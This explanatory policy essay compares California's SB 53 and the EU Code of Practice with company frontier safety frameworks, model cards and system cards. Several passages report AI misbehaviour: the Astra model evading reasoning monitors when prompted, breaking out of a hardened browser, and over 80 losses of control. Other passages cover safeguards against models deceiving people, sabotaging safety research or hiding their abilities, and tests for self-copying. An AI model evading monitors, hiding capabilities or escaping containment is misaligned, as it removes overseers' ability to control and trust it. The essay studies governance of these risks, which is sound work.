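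Read literally, the company's policy allows it to release the model without the extra safeguards, because the result is below the threshold of 3. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.9, so the true figure could easily be above 3. At these success rates, each group would need about 1,400 people to bring the top of the interval down to 3. A cautious company might therefore apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had.

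SB 53 requires the company to have published its approach to the threshold, to follow its framework and to summarise the assessment when it releases the model. If the framework applies the threshold only to the measured ratio, the company has complied. The statute doesn't require a safety margin or an explanation of why the threshold is 3. But if the framework commits the company to act whenever it can't rule out a ratio of 3, releasing the model without the filters would be a violation.

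The Code requires a margin but lets the company choose its size. If the company sets the margin at one-fifth below the line, the trigger is 2.4, and with a result of 2.5, it must add the filters or find another way to make the risk acceptable before release. If it sets the margin at one-tenth, the trigger is 2.7 and the model passes. But the company must then justify such a small margin for a test with such a wide interval, and the AI Office can dispute the justification.

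Suppose the company raises the threshold to 4. Under SB 53, it must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval, and the statute sets no test for the justification. A later model that scored 3.5 could then be released without the filters. Under the Code, the company must also update its framework and give reasons, and with a margin of one-fifth the trigger rises to 3.2. The original model now passes easily, although it hasn't changed. However, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk exists independently of the company's framework. If the Commission has serious, well-founded concerns about the model, it can demand safeguards wherever the threshold is. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53.

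Real changes to a threshold are harder to judge than a change in a single number. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, saying that the new wording tracked the threat better. The old version applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers such as an expert-backed team, while the new one applies to a model that can substitute for scarce world-class specialists. But the old version concerned weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic, and the new one includes weapons comparable to it. Because the revision raised the required capability and lowered the required level of harm, an outsider can't easily tell whether the policy became stricter.

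### When a model crosses the top line

OpenAI was the first of the three to report that a model had reached its highest level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no such standard and expected to update the framework before it needed one.

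On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened its security and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. It separately paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and declared the safeguards sufficient. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

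The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of the project. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not name a minimum refusal rate. It also relied on software that monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, though it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the result, all within four weeks of the first warning. In practice, the top threshold worked as a requirement for stronger safeguards, with a partial pause while OpenAI built them.

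Outside evidence on the rating came in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that that model succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

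The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports weaker results. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the "Elite" grade. The evidence for the rating is still strong, because OpenAI's own testers had watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take over a hardened operating system using previously unknown flaws. The institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its result doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough.

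In California, the Critical rating has no legal effect of its own. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with the framework it has published under the act, which is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Critical definition almost word for word as "Tier 3", but replaces the instruction to halt development with a general rule that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The rule that California can enforce through SB 53 therefore leaves more to OpenAI's judgement than the company's strictest promise, which is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

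Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, OpenAI may proceed with a Tier 3 model only if it finds the risk acceptable, which OpenAI says it has done. Measure 4.1 also requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. Because the cyber scale ends at Tier 3, OpenAI has to add a fourth tier for Astra, and it will again decide for itself where that tier begins.

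## The company safety framework as a legal duty

OpenAI can decide where its own tiers begin because both laws build on a document that developers write themselves. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. California and the EU have since made such documents part of their rules and added new duties of notice. California also penalizes developers that break their own policies, but it left out the part of Anthropic's policy that the company had advertised most, a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

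### Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 dealt only with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events that a model directly causes, that wouldn't have happened without it, and that do damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which exist as soon as a company has the model, because someone could steal the weights or the model could escape.

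Anthropic put its models of the time, such as Claude 2, at ASL-2 and described one higher level, ASL-3. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It would deploy the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

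To notice danger in time, the policy also required Anthropic to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. In the worst case, a model would pass a test just below the warning point and be tested again after its effective compute had grown fourfold. It would then be at about two-thirds of the danger level, so the company would still get the warning before reaching that level.

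If a test gave a warning and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

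Anthropic wrote its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, also advised on the self-copying tests. According to AISafety.info, METR's definition of a responsible scaling policy is that it must state both the level of ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue.

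### How the statute acknowledges its source

Finding (l) of SB 53 states that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" and concludes that reporting must now be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Another finding, in the text that AGORA reproduces, lists the use of industry expertise among the benefits of a more open body of evidence. The law also continues to draw on company practice after enactment, because every framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". When the companies change what they regard as good practice, the required frameworks should change too.

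Anthropic wanted this to happen. In 2026 it explained that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code as results. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. A company has an obvious reason to exaggerate its influence, but the legislature's own finding supports this account, as does GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which describes company frameworks as a foundation for the same three sets of rules. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI.)

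SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten topics. Anthropic's first policy had something on all of them:

| Topic in SB 53 | Precedent in Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Partial: levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels, but no general commitment to follow standards |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Yes: the definition of ASL-3 |
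| 3. Mitigations that depend on test results | Yes: separate security and deployment measures for each level |
| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Yes: deployment measures applied to internal use as well |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | Partial: expert testing and outside advice, but no independent check on the whole policy |
| 6. Updating the framework | Yes: changes needed the board's approval |
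| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Yes: a standard for resisting theft |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Partial: plans for vulnerabilities and for sharing incidents with other developers |
| 9. Internal governance | Yes: a Responsible Scaling Officer who reported to the board each quarter |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including evasion of oversight | Partial: staff would keep logs for 30 days and monitor them for abnormal activity |

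The legislature took its list of subjects almost entirely from existing practice. Its main addition was a way to hold companies to what they had written.

### What the laws added

The most important addition is the duty to comply, with a civil penalty that depends on how serious the violation is. A large developer must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

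SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

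Anthropic originally promised to record any update in the published policy before putting it into effect. SB 53 is less strict, because it lets a company act on a change first and publish it later. Suppose a large developer deletes a promised filter from its framework on 1 March 2027 and releases a model without it the next day. The developer has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons, and until then the public may be reading rules that the company no longer follows. The transparency report that accompanies the model might reveal the change, since it must summarise how the developer fulfilled the framework. The attorney general could also argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, because the statute requires developers to publish and comply with the same document, though its wording doesn't settle the point.

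Commitment 1 of the Code is similar but gives the regulator more. A signatory must create a framework, apply it and keep it up to date. Several of the required contents had precedents in Anthropic's policy. The framework must include trigger points at which the developer will run lighter tests during a model's life, much like Anthropic's tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. Anthropic had promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, although only for its own leadership.

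The Code adds supervision by the EU AI Office. A signatory must give the Office unredacted access to its framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. In the example above, the Office would have the new version by 8 March, with a log explaining how and why it had changed. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it is following that framework, and send the result to the Office. The public gets less than in California, because the Code calls for publishing only a summarised version, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

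### How much of the Code had a precedent

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and several co-authors systematically looked for precedents for the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft, which had sixteen commitments in this area where the final version has ten. For their study, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Code of Practice's Safety and Security Measures*, they searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and collected the passages relevant to each measure. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

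This is good evidence that the drafters of the Code worked mainly with ideas the industry had already written down. It is weaker evidence that the companies were already doing what the Code requires, because a passage can be relevant to a measure but commit the company to much less than the measure requires. The study warns against reading its matches as a sign of legal compliance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a later study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), found almost no company commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, define an acceptable level of risk in terms outsiders could check, or have internal auditors examine risk management. The Code's requirements to justify risk acceptance and report on adherence therefore have less precedent in company practice than its requirement to have a framework.

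### What California dropped

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required a written safety protocol, among other duties. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep its model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released the model if such a risk remained. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, yearly independent audits. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

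Pho recounts that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the state bill. After the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

The new bill changed several times in the legislature in 2025. In an analysis for a California Assembly committee, staff describe amendments that drew on the report of Newsom's expert group. One of these amendments added capability thresholds, now the best-known part of a framework, at the committee stage. The bill still left the size of the penalty blank at that time.

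Business groups resisted the bill, according to the committee's list of supporters and opponents, so it is too simple to say that the industry wrote its own law. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. These business groups were resisting a legal duty to publish a type of document that some of the largest AI companies already published voluntarily.

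In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. For example, a July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The enacted statute does not require these audits, although some summaries still list them. It only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and, with each new model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply without using any outside evaluators, as long as its framework did not promise to use them.

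An outside evaluator usually tests a model, whereas an auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises. Without audits, the attorney general must learn of a breach from the company's own publications, an incident or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But the new protections cover only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

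Some companies had already promised outside audits when the legislature dropped them from the bill. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised yearly external audits of compliance with its framework. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. The idea was available in company practice, so the politics of passing the bill explain the loss of the audits better than cognitive capture does.

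### How good the frameworks are

If a law makes companies follow their own rules, its value depends on those rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish them. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results.

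The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, for example, is the average of the other four figures in its row. The scores here come from a version of the study that the team revised in 2026:

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
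| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing promise on each point. It would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting promises that a competitor has already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long used risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis, even the best combination reaches 39%, which suggests that the methods may still be missing.

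Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for unknown risks, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But ten scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and, without scores for actual airlines or power stations, there is no way to tell how far behind them an AI company with 34% would be. The study measures what a document promises, so a company can score well while ignoring its promises, or badly despite good practices if its document is short. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, so the order of the companies depends a great deal on what a rater counts. The shared gaps are stronger evidence,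 because twelve low scores on the same criterion stay low however the criteria are weighted.

The study's most troubling finding for SB 53 is that most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". A company can hardly violate a promise to consider pausing. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their promises but not for making empty ones, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to replace "will" with "may".

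Two companies made changes of this kind while the study was in progress. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. In September Google DeepMind changed a threshold for AI that speeds up research, replacing the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress with a reference to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Neither company gave a clear justification. Both changes came before SB 53 took effect, so they aren't evidence that the law causes vagueness, but they show how easily a company can make its commitments vaguer. Under SB 53 a company would at least have to give the public a justification for such a change if it was material.

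### Must a developer reduce a risk it has found?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to mitigate a risk it knows about. The law's text supports this objection. The developer has to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" and then do what it has described. If its framework requires only that senior staff weigh the benefits of release against the risks, they can find a serious danger, weigh it and release the model. The company has complied as long as it followed the framework and disclosed an honest summary of the danger.

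The law's defenders mostly reply that it has a different purpose. Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" towards later, stricter rules. If California had prescribed safeguards in 2025, they might have been out of date a year later. A second reply is that SB 53 isn't the only law that applies. Its duties are in addition to those under other laws, and one of its findings is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". If a developer documents a danger and does nothing about it, plaintiffs may use its report against it in a lawsuit.

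The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but the objection still applies to any danger that arises before the stricter rules do. A general duty of reasonable care, as in SB 1047, would also have avoided most of the problem of outdated safeguards, because it doesn't require any particular safeguard. That flexibility would have left developers uncertain, since a court would decide afterwards whether their care had been reasonable.

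Anthropic's first framework contained an unusually strict duty to mitigate, so lawmakers did not inherit the lack of such a duty from company policy. California adopted the framework document and its list of topics, but left the decision to stop with the company.

### When a company rewrites its framework

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own safety policy after the first year and reported several lapses. It said it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one area to provide the promised sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

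If SB 53 had applied to that document, a test three days late would have been a violation, though presumably with a small penalty. Honest self-reports like this are useful to everyone else, but they become riskier to publish when the law fines companies for breaking their own rules. Scaling the penalty to the severity of the violation reduces this problem, but a company can also avoid it by not promising a date.

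In May 2025, Anthropic made a narrower revision, amending a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into operation the same month. Anthropic called the change minor in its log, but a reader could equally see a company adjusting the standard shortly before having to meet it, and the log alone doesn't show which view is correct.

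The rewrite of February 2026 was much larger, because it removed the general promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled this, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers weren't going to face the same limits. Third, some of the protections planned for later levels were probably beyond any one company. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

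The company also said it could have kept the old structure by defining the later levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but decided against it. It replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

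An executive put the reasoning more bluntly, according to Semafor, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, treat the rewrite as an example of how to change a framework openly, because Anthropic explained itself at length. Both judgements can be right, since Anthropic was candid about the change but withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

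SB 53 would not have prevented the rewrite. If the scaling policy had been Anthropic's framework under the act, the company would have easily met its duty to give notice, because it published the new version and its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect.

Anthropic treats its scaling policy as voluntary. It says it meets the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws through other public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it issued in December 2025. OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework from its Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies' policies served as models for the law, but the companies keep them separate from the documents they wrote to comply with it. The published scores therefore describe the voluntary policies. Stelling and colleagues chose to score Anthropic's scaling policy over its compliance documents because they found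 it more comprehensive.

A company's voluntary policy isn't entirely separate from its legal duties, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. The attorney general could use that ban against a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy. But a company that openly abandons a voluntary promise doesn't mislead anyone by not keeping it after that.

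### The first alleged breach

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it said this was its first launch with the safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was applying them as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then ignored part of its own framework. As Fortune (2026) reports, the Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous"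 and pointed to the model's safety report, where it had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only under a narrower condition.

A court would have to settle at least three questions. The first is which document was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, since SB 53 penalises only breaches of that framework. The second is whether a company can clarify an ambiguous rule in a report that it publishes with the model at issue. If it can, a developer could avoid many of its promises by reinterpreting them when it releases a model. The third and hardest is whether a precautionary classification carries every duty that a confirmed one would. A court that said yes would enforce the text strictly, but it would also give companies a reason not to classify a model as High until they had to.

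No SB 53 penalty against OpenAI or any other developer had become public by early December 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that the state was investigating the Hugging Face attack and, more broadly, monitoring whether AI companies were obeying California law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older, more general laws.

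Those laws have practical advantages over SB 53, which gives the attorney general only a civil penalty. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that under the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates, return money to those who lost it and give up profits. These court orders are a larger threat than the penalty for unfair competition, which is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It would take 400 violations to equal the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators, and SB 53 contains no general duty to publish such a count.

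In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Even if other companies have the same problem, that wouldn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

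The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to add in August would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that such a rule might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. SB 53 now requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, while the amendment would require a specific safeguard whether or not the developer had promised one.

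## From model cards and system cards to required transparency reports

A safety framework covers a developer's models in general. SB 53 and the Code also require a document about each new model, and both drew on reports that developers were already publishing. Researchers, mostly at Google, designed the oldest of these, the model card, to show whether a model works equally well for different groups of people, but that purpose has almost disappeared from the legal versions.

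### The model card of 2019

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Organisations were using models in hiring, policing and medicine with little information about where the models failed. For example, commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, which researchers discovered only after the products were in use.

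The model card has nine sections. It starts with basic details of the model, followed by its intended uses and the uses it is unsuited to. It then lists the factors that could affect performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data and the results. Ethical considerations and caveats come last.

The central demand is that developers report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. Suppose a face detector misses 20 of 100 older women and 20 of 100 younger men, but none of 100 younger women or 100 older men. Its error rate is 10% for women, men, older people and younger people alike. Only a table that combines sex with age shows that all the errors fall on older women and younger men.

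In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues found that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people. Another sample card compared two versions of a toxic-comment detector. The first performed badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better.

Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading results, so they recommended other checks, such as third-party audits. California made a version of the document compulsory but did not require the audits.

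### GPT-4 and the turn to dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, credits model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration. The word "system" reflects its wider scope, which includes the model and what surrounds it, such as usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card is about 60 pages long and deals mostly with the harm people could do with GPT-4 and how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent it.

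OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, many of them for red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers to find a system's flaws. They worked with an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards and with versions that had more. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet.

The GPT-4 system card still listed bias as one of twelve areas of risk, and OpenAI reported that the model reinforced stereotypes about marginalised groups. But OpenAI described its evidence for this as qualitative, whereas a model card would have given error rates for each group.

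In explaining how it had chosen the risks, OpenAI said that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its recruitment had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This was an early acknowledgement by a company of how a blind spot could enter a type of document that legislators later adopted.

### SB 53's transparency report

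Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish seven basic items before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to provide these summaries, so it can comply with a half-page report that doesn't mention testing.

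In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer that puts this information in "a system card or model card" is "deemed in compliance", so an existing company document can satisfy the statute. The card must still contain all the required information, so even a long one that omitted the supported languages would not comply.

The rule avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also leaves the design of the report to the companies. The legislature had called for "standardized" reporting, yet the statute standardises only the list of topics. It doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how to present the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from the company's earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted cards to help people choose between models, but readers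 of system cards often can't compare two models from the same company without relying on the company's own comparison.

### Europe's two documents

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to keep technical documentation. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and training methods. The Code turns these into a Model Documentation Form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) specifies who may receive each item. For example, the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

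The form has short fields, so it looks more like the 2019 model card than a system card does. But the form has no field for test results.

For models with systemic risk, Commitment 7 of the Code requires developers to include those results in a Model Report. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, identify conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also supply all test results relevant to the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder to show a model only at its best or worst. By contrast, OpenAI acknowledged that the examples in its GPT-4 system card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular problems.

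A Model Report must also cover the limits of the safeguards, the security of the weights and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. The developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify not having used any. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

| Subject | 2019 model card | SB 53 transparency report | Model Documentation Form | Model Report |
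|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a list of restricted uses | Yes |
| Training data | Where possible | No | Yes, in detail | General description |
| Test results | Yes, for the model's intended task | Summary of catastrophic risk (large developers) | No | Yes, for systemic risk |
| Results for separate groups | Yes | No | No | Not specifically |
| Safeguards | Brief | Summary (large developers) | No | Yes, in detail |
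| Outside testing | No | Extent of involvement (large developers) | No | Available reports, or reasons for having none |
| Main readers | Anyone | The public | Regulators on request; companies building on the model | The AI Office |

### The loss of group-by-group results

The Documentation Form has a field for methods of addressing "identifiable biases" in the training data. A developer can complete the field in about 200 words without giving an error rate. The information goes to regulators on request, but not automatically to companies that build on the model.

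Suppose one of those companies turns the model into software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk and requires its instructions to describe, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. Another part of the Act therefore includes what Mitchell and colleagues demanded. But the company would have to run the group tests itself or ask the developer for help. If the developer is a signatory, it must normally answer within 14 days when the company needs the information to meet its own duties.

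The laws' focus on catastrophic and systemic risks explains the omission of group results better than technical difficulty does. A developer would have to report on discrimination in a Model Report only if it identified discrimination as a systemic risk, and discrimination isn't one of the four risks that the Code names. The technical difficulty is that a general-purpose model has countless tasks, so no single table of group results could cover it, whereas a smile detector has one task and a fairly clear population to test it on. A developer could still test a few common uses of a general-purpose model, such as summarising job applications.

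The companies still cover the subject to some extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on political even-handedness, social bias and performance in different languages. OpenAI's Astra card includes separate safety tests for users under 18. SB 53 requires less in this area than these companies already publish.

### Who reads the reports, and what companies may remove

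Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide audience, including people harmed by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. The report California requires is also public, but most of its substance is in summaries. Companies give the European Commission far more detail, most of it in confidence. A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In practice, a company can publish one card worldwide, so Europeans can read the information that California requires.

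SB 53's redaction rules apply to transparency reports as well as frameworks. The developer must explain what it removed, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and the statute doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted version to the state.

The duty to explain redactions has limited effect because the statute requires only summaries. A developer that blacks out one of twelve test results must explain why, but if it writes only that "our tests indicated low risk", it has redacted nothing and owes no explanation. The ban on misleading statements would prohibit such a summary only if omitting the result made it misleading.

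The Code, by contrast, requires a signatory to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, unless national security law requires redactions. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must supply an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. In the public summary, the company may omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

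### The model specification

Measure 7.1 of the Code also requires a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, "often known as a 'model specification'". The specification must cover the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and the topics it should refuse. It must also include the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts.

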